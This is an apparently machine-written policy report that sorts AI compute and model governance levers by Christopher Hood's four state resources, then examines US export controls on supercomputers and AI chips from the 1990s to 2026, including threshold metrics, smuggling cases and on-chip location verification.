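# Classifying Compute and Model Governance Levers by the State Power They Rely On

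## Four kinds of state power and the AI levers that use them

Compute and model governance is the part of AI policy that covers compute, meaning the chips and data centres companies use to train and run AI systems, and the models that training produces. A lever is any specific measure a government can use to intervene in either. For example, a government can order a developer to report what it is building, refuse a chipmaker permission to sell abroad, help pay for a factory, buy a model for its own offices on certain terms, or hire people to test a model.

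Levers can be sorted by what a government must already have to use them, although people usually argue about whether they are too harsh on start-ups or too soft on the largest companies. A regulator with broad legal powers can compel a company to hand over a safety report, but without engineers it cannot tell whether the report is any good. A state laboratory that has engineers but no legal powers can evaluate only the models that companies agree to lend it. The difference matters a great deal for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, because their makers know far more about them than any official does (economists call this an information asymmetry) and often replace them within months.

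### Hood's scheme

Sorting by resources goes back to Christopher Hood's *Tools of Government* (1983). Hood wanted a scheme that covered every policy instrument a government could use, and he settled on four resources: nodality, authority, treasure and organisation (NATO). *The Tools of Government in the Digital Age* (Hood and Margetts, 2007) revised the book for the internet era, with more on how governments get information and how their tools had changed.

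Nodality means being at the centre of social and information networks, so that people bring news to the government and listen to what it says. Authority is the legal or official power "to demand, forbid, guarantee, adjudicate", according to the blog ICTlogy's notes on a lecture by Helen Margetts. Because this includes the power to guarantee, certifying that a model has passed a test is an exercise of authority, just as a ban is. Treasure is money, or anything else the state can exchange. Organisation is the state's own people, skills, land, buildings and equipment, with which it can act directly.

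Government can use each resource to take in information or to try to change something outside itself, such as people's behaviour. Hood called tools for the first use detectors and tools for the second effectors. Page and McLean (2025) note in *Christopher Hood*, their memoir for the British Academy, that authority, for instance, covers both demands for information and binding instructions.

For AI, the eight combinations look roughly like this. An agency at the centre of the field hears from researchers who have found a flaw, and it can publish a warning that companies and their customers will read. A law can require a developer to hand over test results, or to hold back a model until an official approves its release. A state can pay for information, for example by rewarding anyone who reports smuggled chips, or pay to change behaviour, for example by subsidising a factory. A state with its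 own engineers can examine what a model does, or build a large computer and decide who can use it.

Hood also gave each resource a limit. Nodality depends on credibility, so if a government warns of dangers that never appear, fewer people will heed its next warning. Authority extends only as far as the government's legal standing, which may end at the limits of a statute or at a national border. Treasure runs out, and recipients can spend it on things they would have done anyway. Organisation has limited capacity, and forty testers, for example, cannot properly examine four hundred models. These limits are probably the most useful part of the scheme for working out why a particular lever failed, because they suggest where to look first.

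Hood asked in 1983 whether gathering and displaying tools was any more useful than collecting stamps. According to Page and McLean, he answered that his typology mostly helps people make sense of complexity, and might get policymakers to think a bit more about what they are doing. That seems right. The typology classifies levers, but explaining why one works requires evidence from cases.

Another drawback of Hood's scheme is that it treats government as a "black box" instead of looking inside at its institutions, a distinction Margetts and Hood (2016) draw in *Tools Approaches*. *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a short guide from the International Public Policy Association, calls the result simple and elegant but a radical simplification. This can mislead in AI policy, where one agency may hold the legal power while another employs the engineers. Under Hood's scheme, "the state"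 has both, even if the two agencies never communicate.

### What the rival schemes bring out

Hood's classification is one of many. Salamon (2001), in *The New Governance and the Tools of Public Action*, mentions earlier inventories that ran from ten tools to sixty-three. The best-known alternative is Evert Vedung's much shorter division of policy instruments into carrots, sticks and sermons, according to how much force each involves. Salamon points out that Vedung drew on F.C.J. van der Doelen's earlier division into economic, legal and communications tools.

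Three of Hood's four resources have obvious but loose counterparts in Vedung's scheme: treasure matches carrots, authority matches sticks, and nodality matches sermons. The match is loose because Vedung's scheme tracks the degree of force, which Hood's does not. Hood would file both a ban on a model and an optional safety certificate under authority, but the company subject to them would call the ban a stick and the certificate something close to a carrot. A new grant and a threat to cancel an existing contract both draw on treasure, yet they feel quite different to the recipient.

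However, Vedung's typology has no obvious place for a government that builds its own computer. It also lacks detectors, the tools a government uses to find things out. Vedung defined policy instruments as techniques for ensuring support and for effecting or preventing social change, and finding things out does not clearly fall under any of those. This is a large omission when the state's main problem is ignorance, and it is the best reason to start from Hood.

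Salamon argued that tools have many sides and are better compared along several dimensions than sorted into a single classification. One dimension is coerciveness, the extent to which a tool restricts behaviour rather than just encouraging or discouraging it. He put liability and public information at the low end, grants, loans and contracts in the middle, and regulation at the top. He expected more coercive tools to be more effective, other things being equal, but harder to manage, because an agency has to keep up with thousands of decisions inside hundreds of private organisations.

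Directness is the extent to which the body that authorises or pays for an activity also carries it out. Salamon's standard example of an indirect tool is the loan guarantee, in which commercial bankers with their own priorities run a government programme. He estimated that only about 5% of the United States federal government's activity in 1999 consisted of goods and services it delivered itself. Cloud customer checks are an equivalent in AI policy, because they require companies that rent out computing power to find out who their customers are. Hood's scheme would classify these checks only as authority. Salamon's would also take into account that the checking is done by the cloud company's own staff, who have an interest in making the sale.

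Automaticity is how far a tool relies on institutions that already exist, such as the market, the tax system or the courts. A liability rule can use the courts from the day it takes effect, whereas a new testing institute has to hire staff first. Visibility is how clearly a tool's cost shows up in budgets. A subsidy appears in the public accounts, but the cost of complying with a regulation appears mostly in companies' accounts, and Salamon thought this gave governments short of money a strong incentive to regulate. Two levers can rely on the same power in Hood's sense and still differ on all these dimensions.

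### A rule for levers that mix powers

The main objection to Hood's scheme is that real measures mix the four powers. Salamon observed that the tools of public action "rarely appear in pure form", and IPPA's guide assumes that any policy uses some combination of the four. If so, we may learn very little from sorting levers by power.

*New policy tools and traditional policy models* (Howlett, Giest and colleagues, 2025) sorts each tool by the resource it relies on most heavily, so it puts a subsidy under treasure and a public enterprise under organisation. This works well for simple tools. When a tool relies on several powers, people can disagree about which one it relies on most, and the classification leaves out the others, which may be the ones that cause problems.

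A stricter rule takes two steps: split the lever into its parts, then ask of each part which power it could not work without.

A duty to report large training runs relies on three of the four kinds of state power. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and the duty typically applies to any company whose run exceeds a set number of operations, called a threshold. The central part of the lever is the command to report, which needs authority because a company with something awkward to disclose could otherwise keep quiet. The penalty for not reporting needs authority too. Receiving the reports takes nodality, which here means a standing channel with an office that developers know and trust with secrets, and with links to the other agencies that would need to act. Organisation provides staff who understand training well enough to notice when a reported figure looks wrong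 and to revise the threshold as training methods change. The duty doesn't use treasure, because nobody is paying the company to report.

Dividing the reporting duty this way shows at least three separate ways it can fail: companies may not comply, officials may not read the reports, or an official may see a danger in a report but have no way to tell anyone who can use the information. A critic who classifies the whole duty under "authority" would look only for the first failure.

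The rule has to leave out whatever all levers need. *All tools are informational now* (2022) points out that every instrument depends on communication between the state and its targets, because people have to hear about a new law or tax rate before they can respond to it. Read literally, the rule would make every lever depend on nodality. It would also make every lever depend on treasure, since officials draw salaries, and on organisation, since they need desks. So treasure counts only where money or some other asset changes what the company does, nodality only where a part depends on the state's particular place in the flow of information, and organisation only where a part takes skills or equipment beyond those of an ordinary office. Applying these limits takes some judgement, and two careful people could fill in a few cells of the table below differently.

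It also helps to ignore a measure's name when classifying it. Salamon recalls that President Roosevelt insisted on a symbolic employee contribution to Social Security so that supporters could sell the program as "insurance", although it lacked most features of insurance. Names can mislead in AI policy too. If companies sign a "voluntary" accord because they hope for government contracts, the accord relies partly on treasure.

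| Lever | Power its central part could not work without | What its other parts need | Detector or effector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Authority: the law compels the report | Organisation to read it, nodality to receive it | Detector |
| Incident reporting | Authority if compulsory, nodality if people come forward freely | Organisation to investigate | Detector |
| Published test results | Nodality: buyers, investors and the press take notice | Organisation to run the tests, or authority to make companies publish theirs | Effector |
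| Compute thresholds | Authority: the number settles who falls under a rule | Organisation to revise the number | Depends on the rule it belongs to |
| Export licences | Authority: a sale without permission is illegal | Organisation to check buyers, nodality with allied governments | Effector, and detector through the applications |
| Cloud customer checks | Authority: providers must identify who rents their chips | Organisation to follow up suspicious cases | Detector, and effector if providers must refuse service |
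| On-chip mechanisms | Authority: chipmakers must build in a feature that records or limits use | Organisation to verify the feature and act on its signals | Both |
| Model approval | Authority: release is illegal until the state permits it | Organisation to judge the application | Both |
| Liability | Authority: courts can award damages | Little: plaintiffs and existing courts do the work | Effector, and detector through evidence in lawsuits |
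| Procurement terms | Treasure: the company wants the contract | Organisation to write and check the terms | Effector |
| Subsidies | Treasure: the company wants the money | Organisation to vet projects, authority to reclaim funds | Effector |
| Equity stakes | Treasure: the state buys shares | Organisation to make use of an owner's votes and information | Both |
| Public compute | Organisation: the state runs the machines | Treasure to buy them; if the state only rents capacity for others, treasure is central | Effector |
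| State testing institutes | Organisation: the state's own experts examine models | Authority or nodality to get access | Detector |
| Requests and voluntary accords | Nodality: companies listen to the state | Whatever power officials could use after a refusal | Both |

Export licences and model approval are both forms of licensing, which forbids an activity until the state permits it. About half the levers in the table rely on authority. Organisation is rarely listed first, but it appears in every row except liability and voluntary accords.

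Governments' own plans have a different emphasis. OBVIA's *Report on Public Policy Tools in Government AI Strategies Released* describes a study by Steve Jacob and Justin Lawarée, who found nearly 500 measures in 28 AI strategies from Canada, the United States, France, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The most common measures developed organisational capabilities or used economic means, which are close to Hood's organisation and treasure. This is unsurprising, since many such strategies exist to promote an industry, and the count gives a training course the same weight as a ban.

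### Why chips are easier to govern than algorithms or data

Many of these levers target hardware because states can control it more easily than data or algorithms. Developers need data, algorithms and compute to make a model. Data and algorithms are intangible, so anyone can copy them, and one person's use doesn't limit another's. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute differs from them in four respects.

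Compute is detectable because large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in one data centre, and a building that draws so much electricity is hard to hide. It is excludable because chips are physical objects that a seller can decline to ship. It is also quantifiable. For example, if a data centre runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of that speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the total is 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or roughly 3 × 10^25 operations. An official who knows the number of chips and the dates can do this calculation without seeing the model and compare the result with a threshold, but there is no comparable calculation for the cleverness of an algorithm.

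Finally, only a few companies can make the chips. As of 2024, the Dutch firm ASML made all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured most of the leading AI chips. A government with influence over one of these companies can affect the whole industry without dealing with each developer.

Sastry and colleagues say that these properties can strengthen three capacities: visibility into who is developing what (Salamon uses "visibility" in a different sense), allocation of resources towards beneficial uses, and enforcement of rules. In Hood's terms, visibility is detection, and enforcement is mostly authority used as an effector. Allocation can use treasure or authority, since a state can steer compute by paying for it or by restricting its sale.

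The paper acknowledges that compute controls have limits. Better algorithms and chips let developers do more with a given number of operations or a given budget, so what a fixed threshold captures changes over time. A small specialised model may be dangerous and need little compute. Controls also give people a reason to smuggle, disguise what they are doing, or build a separate supply chain. They risk reducing privacy, leaking commercial secrets and putting too much power in a few hands, and the paper advises governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

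The algorithmic objection seems to me the most serious for thresholds, and much less so for the underlying case.

A number written into law can go out of date in a year or two. But an agency can still use chip counts to identify which companies to watch, as long as the most capable models take far more hardware than the rest.

### How speed and ignorance strain each power

Frontier AI moves quickly and its makers know more than the state. These two facts press on all four powers, though in different places.

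According to *Who is driving the conversation?* (2024), a study of British MPs and journalists on social media, governments once had nodality almost by virtue of being governments but now have to compete for it. In frontier AI, the strongest competitor is the developer, which announces the model and usually publishes the first test results. An official who learns of a new capability from the company's website is no more central to the network than any other reader. The speed of AI development is less of a problem here, because a government can issue a warning within hours. But officials may be tempted to issue one before anyone has checked the facts, which would damage the government's credibility.

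Rapid technological change weakens authority more than it weakens the other powers. Legislators write rules for the technology they can see, and companies then adapt. Salamon cites the economist Charles Schultze, who described regulation as a race in which companies find loopholes, the regulator closes them, and the volume of rules keeps growing. Regulators' ignorance makes it harder for them to keep up, because a company that is legally required to produce a document still chooses how to describe its own model.

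Salamon also links authority to capture, the tendency of a regulator to serve the firms it regulates. In his account, the political movement that won the law fades, leaving the agency to face hostile companies that use every legal protection they have. The agency then seeks terms both sides can accept. Information asymmetry is plausibly a second cause of capture, since an agency that relies on companies to explain the technology may come to share their view of its risks.

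When a state uses treasure, it is hard to judge how much to offer. Salamon borrows the word "enoughsmanship" from urban development specialists to describe offering just enough subsidy to bring about an investment that would not otherwise happen. To do this, an official needs to know what the company would do without the money, and the company has every reason not to reveal that. A chip factory also takes years to build, so the state has to commit its money long before it knows what the industry will need.

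Organisation is the only power that directly reduces the asymmetry. State engineers with access to a model can test it themselves instead of relying on the company's description. But their skills and equipment become outdated quickly, and the companies they examine can afford to hire them away. Howlett and colleagues list weak technical literacy and the greater resources of the technology giants among governments' difficulties with AI, and both affect this power most.

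### Three questions for every case

Evidence that a lever existed and that companies filled in the forms is not enough to show that it worked. The same three questions apply to each case from here on.

A lever used as an effector succeeds if it changes what firms do. This is harder to establish than it looks, because a company may have been planning the change already. A lever used as a detector succeeds if it lets officials make a decision they could not have made before, regardless of how much paperwork they receive. Levers also need to keep pace with the industry, since a rule that suited one year's products may miss the next year's. This can be judged by how long the state took to revise the rule and what companies did in the meantime.

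These three questions mostly cover effectiveness and a little of manageability, but Salamon also judges tools by efficiency, equity and political legitimacy. A lever could pass all three questions and still cost far more than it was worth. The report also includes good evidence on cost or fairness where it exists.

The cases include both AI levers and older levers from other industries. The AI levers are those that governments have tried, or come close to trying, on chips and frontier models. Most are so new that there is more evidence about compliance than about results, so the report also uses older cases. Each older case had to involve an industry that changed quickly for its time and whose companies knew more than their regulator, and a lever that relied on the same power as one now used for AI. Export limits on supercomputers, chemical release reports, banks' own risk models, the approval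 of medicines, research rules for gene-splicing, and public money for chipmakers all meet both conditions. Most of the cases are American, because the United States has many of the leading AI companies and long public records of its earlier attempts. The cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because they are not a random sample.

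## Export limits on computing hardware, from supercomputers to AI chips

Export limits rely on a state's authority over its border, which it exercises by licensing listed products and destinations. The United States applied such limits to computers throughout the 1990s and has applied them to AI chips since October 2022. In both periods, officials used a performance threshold to decide which hardware to restrict. The older threshold lasted about fifteen years and Congress's auditors reviewed it repeatedly, so it offers the best evidence of how such thresholds work over time.

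### A limit measured in MTOPS

From 1991 to 2006 the Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Exporters multiplied the number of operations each processor could complete per second by a factor for the length of the numbers, 1/3 + (length in bits)/96. This meant 64-bit operations counted in full and 32-bit operations counted for two-thirds. Where processors shared memory, the first counted in full and each of the others at 75%. Four processors that shared memory and were rated at 1,000 MTOPS each therefore came to 1,000 + 3 × 750, or 3,250 MTOPS.

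Export ratings were designed to be calculated without running the machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), a manual from the Commerce Department's export office, explains that a rating has to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and expressible as one number. Meeting these requirements made the ratings less accurate. According to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), the MTOPS rating (millions of theoretical operations per second) depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly a machine fetched data from memory or moved it between processors. Real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

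The limit also varied with the buyer's country. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 2 included much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and at first had a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. The rules essentially banned exports to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya.

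McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) give the history of the limit in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress. The limits in the first two rows below applied before the tiers existed.

| Date announced or issued | Tier 3, civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Tier 3, military buyers (MTOPS) | Tier 2 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
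| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 20,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 33,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 45,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Merged into tier 1 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | – |

### How fast the threshold had to rise

Between 1992 and 2002 the limit rose from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS, a factor of about 974, doubling about every twelve months. Some of this rise came from a decision to relax controls after the Cold War, so the civilian limit of January 1996 is probably a fairer starting point. From there the limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every fifteen months. The rise sped up towards the end, with the limit increasing almost sevenfold between August 2000 and January 2002, a doubling every six months.

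Individual chips improved more slowly than that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) puts Intel's 386 processor, released in 1985, at roughly 6 MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson put a single Itanium, Intel's server chip of the early 2000s, at 6,500. Between the two chips, performance doubled about every nineteen months.

Much of the difference came from the number of processors in each machine. In August 2000 officials set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because they expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 to be widely available early the next year. The January 2002 limit of 190,000 matched the rating of a popular server with 32 Itanium processors. That server's rating was 7.3 times the eight-processor machine's because it had four times as many processors and each contributed about 1.8 times as much. Manufacturers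 can add processors to a machine much sooner than they can design a chip four times as fast, so a limit based on whole machines had to rise faster than chip performance.

Officials were following the mass market, but they never settled how common a machine had to be before they stopped controlling it. Johnson (2000), in *Export Controls*, told a Senate committee on GAO's behalf that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the two terms used to justify the increases. Congress had tried to change this reasoning through its defence act for 1998, which required the President to report on all the military uses of computers below each new limit and what those uses would mean for national security. GAO counted 172 military applications that had run on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and found that the President's report of August 2000 covered 22. When the limit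 rose to 190,000 MTOPS, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the justification again focused on availability.

In 1998, GAO recorded the Commerce Department's argument that many military tasks ran well on machines nobody could control, and that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. The design of the F-22, then America's most advanced fighter, lends some support to this view. Its designers used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, about a quarter of the power of the multi-processor chips in mass production a few years later. But the Defense Department listed high-performance computing among its militarily critical technologies in the same period, and if Commerce was right, it made more sense to drop the control than to keep raising its threshold. In January 2001, President Clinton supported ending the computer controls but kept them because the 1998 act required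 it.

An export limit that is raised to keep pace with the market looks up to date, but it no longer reflects how dangerous the hardware is. Leaving the limit fixed would eventually restrict ordinary computers. Intel rates the Pentium Gold G5620, a recent processor for inexpensive desktop computers, at 218,000 MTOPS, so a machine with one of these chips would have needed a licence for China under the 2002 limit.

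### Clusters and foreign suppliers

The usual argument for each increase was that buyers could get similar machines elsewhere. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found very little evidence of this. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the market abroad and had to follow American rules. Three Japanese companies competed worldwide, but two of them reported no sales in tier 3 countries. American manufacturers couldn't name any sale they had lost there to a foreign rival. Japan and Germany had similar controls, and China, India and Russia built only small numbers of weaker machines.

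Two years later GAO nevertheless called the whole system ineffective, because buyers could link ordinary computers into a cluster instead of buying one large machine. Engineers had already built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time, from commercially available parts. Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, found that clustering added only 10% to 30% to the cost of the computers.

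Clusters had drawbacks. They performed at best about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines, and some problems can't be split into parts that run at the same time. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, also stressed that a cluster is harder to run than to build. A country with plenty of cheap skilled labour could tolerate most of these drawbacks.

Both GAO reports were probably right, although they seem to contradict each other. The United States had as much authority as ever over finished supercomputers, but these were no longer scarce, and it had hardly any control over the components, which its own companies were selling. In early 2000, those companies could export processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China and Russia without a licence.

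### The 2006 formula

In April 2006 the bureau replaced MTOPS with a rating in weighted teraflops, or trillions of adjusted calculations per second, and set the limit at 0.75. The new formula counted only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplied the result by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and by 0.3 for all other processors.

Two worked examples in the bureau's guide show how the formula treated clusters. A processor that runs at 2.6 gigahertz and completes two calculations per cycle does 5.2 billion calculations a second, or 0.0052 teraflops. Multiplying by the 0.3 weight gives a score of 0.00156. A Cray XT3, which joined 1,024 such processors with the company's own network, scored 1,024 × 0.00156, or about 1.6, more than twice the limit. A cluster of four-processor servers joined by ordinary Ethernet scored 0.00624, the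 same as a single server, however many servers it had. The Cray's 1,024 processors would therefore have scored 256 times lower if they had been divided among 256 of those servers.

The bureau dealt with clusters by not counting them. It chose the 0.75 threshold partly because Chinese clusters were already on the public list of the world's 500 fastest computers, while sellers could still withhold specialised networks and vector machines. This narrowed the control to hardware it could realistically restrict. As GAO pointed out in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the change still lacked the security analysis that the 1998 act called for.

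### AI chips since October 2022

In October 2022 the bureau issued new controls, this time on chips rather than whole computers. *A Growing Yard*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes their aim as denying cutting-edge AI chips to China. The rules also covered equipment for making advanced chips.

A chip needed a licence if it met two thresholds. Its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, had to reach 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second threshold addressed the weakness of MTOPS, because chips that exchange data slowly work poorly as a cluster. Nvidia's A100, which did 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, scored 4,992 and had a link of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed at the same speed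 but had a link of 400 gigabytes a second.

The bureau closed this gap a year later by dropping the link test and adding a measure of performance per square millimetre of chip, so that sellers could not avoid the controls by replacing one large chip with many small ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, about 15% of the score of its leading chip, the H100, and just under the 2,400 at which a lower band of controls began. But the H20 moved data in and out of memory faster than the H100, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when running a finished model rather than training one. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock and orders.

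Buyers in the 1990s got around the threshold by combining machines, and after 2022 the seller lawfully avoided it by designing chips that stayed below it. This seems hard to prevent when one company supplies most of the market and can read the rule before designing a chip. A metric can also suit some products poorly. CSET notes that makers of general-purpose processors often don't report the figure the bureau uses, although the controls cover some of their products.

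The outgoing Biden administration also brought back country tiers in January 2025, when it published the "diffusion rule". The rule gave 18 close partners largely free access to American AI chips, capped how many most other countries could buy, and kept the near-ban on China and other countries under arms embargo. The administration wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries. Chipmakers and several governments in the middle group objected, and in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The rule would also have covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. In June 2026 the government issued an export order against Anthropic's models.

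### Licences in return for revenue

In August 2025 the government agreed to license the H20 for China, and Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump extended the arrangement to the H200, a much stronger chip, with the government's share raised to 25%. Until then, the bureau had presumed it would refuse applications to export any chip scoring above 4,800 to China. Under a January 2026 rule, it would consider applications case by case for chips scoring below 21,000, as long as their memory speed was under a set limit, a third party in the United States had tested them, and the seller shipped less than half as many to China as it sold at home. Because the chips entered the United States for testing, the government could collect its 25% as an import tariff.

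The rise from 4,800 in October 2022 to 21,000 in January 2026 is a doubling about every eighteen months. That is slower than the rise in the MTOPS limit and close to the nineteen-month doubling time for individual chips in that era. The comparison is rough because 4,800 was the level at which exports began to need a licence, while 21,000 is the level at which a licence is likely to be refused.

In Hood's terms, the state was exchanging authority for treasure. This can be defended on the grounds that a tax keeps Chinese developers on American hardware and software, makes smuggling less worthwhile, and brings in money that a ban doesn't. But it weakens the authority, because each refusal now costs the Treasury revenue, and an official who wants to refuse on security grounds has to argue against that revenue. It also makes the danger harder to believe in, because a 25% payment would not make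 a chip that really threatened national security safe. The first deal was also on weak legal ground, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. Collecting the money as a tariff on imports looks like a way round both prohibitions.

Congress has mostly tried to influence these decisions through the annual defence bill. The act for 1998 required exporters to notify the government before shipping computers to tier 3 countries, and made the President wait six months before raising the notification level. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 to keep those provisions. In October 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the defence bill. The measure would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Negotiators left it out of the final bill that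 December, and the President continued to decide what could be sold.

### Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against Shuwei Shao, the chief executive of a Chinese electronics company, for conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. The servers were worth around $2.5 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Shao placed orders on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company, and of customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military, and that those involved deceived American inspectors about where the servers were. The department wrote that Megaspeed "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services" while helping to divert controlled technology (Shalev, *FBI Charges a Multibillion-Dollar Plot to Ship Nvidia Chips to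 China*, 2026). No jury has yet heard these allegations.

Nvidia had stopped sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, fourteen months earlier. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Executives Give Conflicting Accounts of Megaspeed Sales Halt* (2026) reports that Tim Teter, the general counsel, said he told chief executive Jensen Huang about the halt "right away", while Huang said he learned of it much later. Shalev gave 10 December as the date for Huang's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, and 17 December for testimony by Howard Lutnick, who became Commerce Secretary in 2025.

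If the charges are true, inspectors did check, and someone deceived them. The failure would be more one of organisation than of authority, since the law already forbade the shipments. The export bureau is small for what it polices. In the 2024 fiscal year it had between 500 and 600 staff and a budget of about $191 million. The servers in this case were worth about thirteen times that budget, and the country exports roughly $2 trillion of goods a year.

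The bureau had the same problem with supercomputers. The 1998 act required officials to check on shipments to tier 3 countries after delivery. In January 2002 an official told Congress that about 700 checks were outstanding, including some on machines too old to still need a licence.

### What a chip could report about itself

An export licence specifies where a chip may go but gives officials no way to find out where it is a year later. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the central gap in the chip controls is that they assume someone can verify the end user after the sale and spot diversion through third countries, without providing a means of doing either. This gap has led to interest in chips that report on themselves, which would serve as detectors.

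Location verification is the simplest version. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key that never leaves the hardware, and the server times the reply. Because signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is but never closer, so an honest owner may have to explain a delay. An owner in China can't make a chip appear to be in Singapore without gaining access to the key or moving the chip.

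This looks feasible soon, because recent data-centre chips already contain keys of this kind. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built software that could show a chip's location, but customers could choose whether to install it, so it would do little to stop smugglers. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2025, would require location verification for exported chips.

Metering, a more ambitious proposal, would have a chip count the operations it performs and perhaps stop at a limit, so that officials could detect a large training run as well as a missing chip. Ansari grades 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative, and places on-chip metering in the third group. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, but they were designed for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's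 firmware. A second design routes all of the chip's traffic through a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure. This would be easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. A third design spreads about 10,000 tiny locks across the chip. They would take up less than 1% of an H100, but each lock would be physically exposed.

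Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips carry them. By then other countries may make their own advanced chips, which would make American authority over chip design less effective. Billing records at cloud companies get the top grade today because providers already log how many chips a customer rents and for how long. These records cover only chips rented through cloud companies, and they are reliable only if the provider is honest, which prosecutors say Megaspeed was not.

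GAO described a version of this in 2000 as "tagging and remote monitoring", and the objections haven't changed much. Experts warned that it needed the buyer's cooperation, that someone with unsupervised access could tamper with it, that it couldn't show what a computer was being used for, and that it would put off legitimate foreign customers. Recent events give the last objection some support. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chip might contain tracking or remote shutdown features, which Nvidia denied.

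Ansari argues that chips need only reveal tampering, not prevent it. Inspectors of nuclear material rely on the same principle when they use seals that show whether someone has broken them. If a chip stops reporting or signals a broken seal, a small bureau has a reason to inspect that customer first, which is very useful when it can visit only a few.

### Did the controls slow China down?

People who think the controls worked point to what Chinese developers say and buy. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. An American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 of them that year. The charges of December 2026 also support this view, because there would be little reason to take the legal risk of diverting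 $2.5 billion of servers if equally good ones were for sale in China.

Sceptics reply that DeepSeek trained one of the best open models of its time on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall under the 2022 threshold, and that its engineers learned to get more out of each chip because chips were scarce. They also think the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers, which subsidies couldn't do. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had gone from 95% to zero. When the US government allowed H20 sales to China again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip.

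American computer companies similarly argued in the MTOPS years that lost sales would fund foreign rivals, who would then overtake them. The argument was not very convincing then because China was too small a market. It bought 3% of American exports of computers and components in 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. The argument is stronger now, since China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue, or $17 billion, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.

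The two sides are partly arguing about different effects. The controls can leave Chinese developers with fewer good chips this year and also give China a stronger chip industry in ten years. The first effect is easier to believe because it requires only that licensing keep some chips out. The second requires Chinese factories to do without the most advanced lithography machines, which ASML has never been able to sell them. That effect is also hard to separate from what China was already doing, since Beijing set up its main semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before the controls. The A800, the H20, the later licences and the smuggling make all of the evidence harder to interpret, because nobody has seen what controls without those gaps would have done.

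### Behaviour, information and pace

Export limits clearly change what firms do. Nvidia designed products around them, wrote off billions and gave up part of its revenue to get a licence. It is less clear that firms changed in the way officials wanted, since the quickest response to a threshold was to make a chip just below it. The MTOPS limit probably stopped fewer sales than its years in force suggest, because officials tended to raise it before a new class of machine reached the mass market. It did block some exports of the largest machines. The United States refused several Russian requests for computers for nuclear work, but Russia's weapons laboratory at Sarov then evaded the licence rules to get 16 IBM machines, and moved them to a commercial centre only after two years of negotiation.

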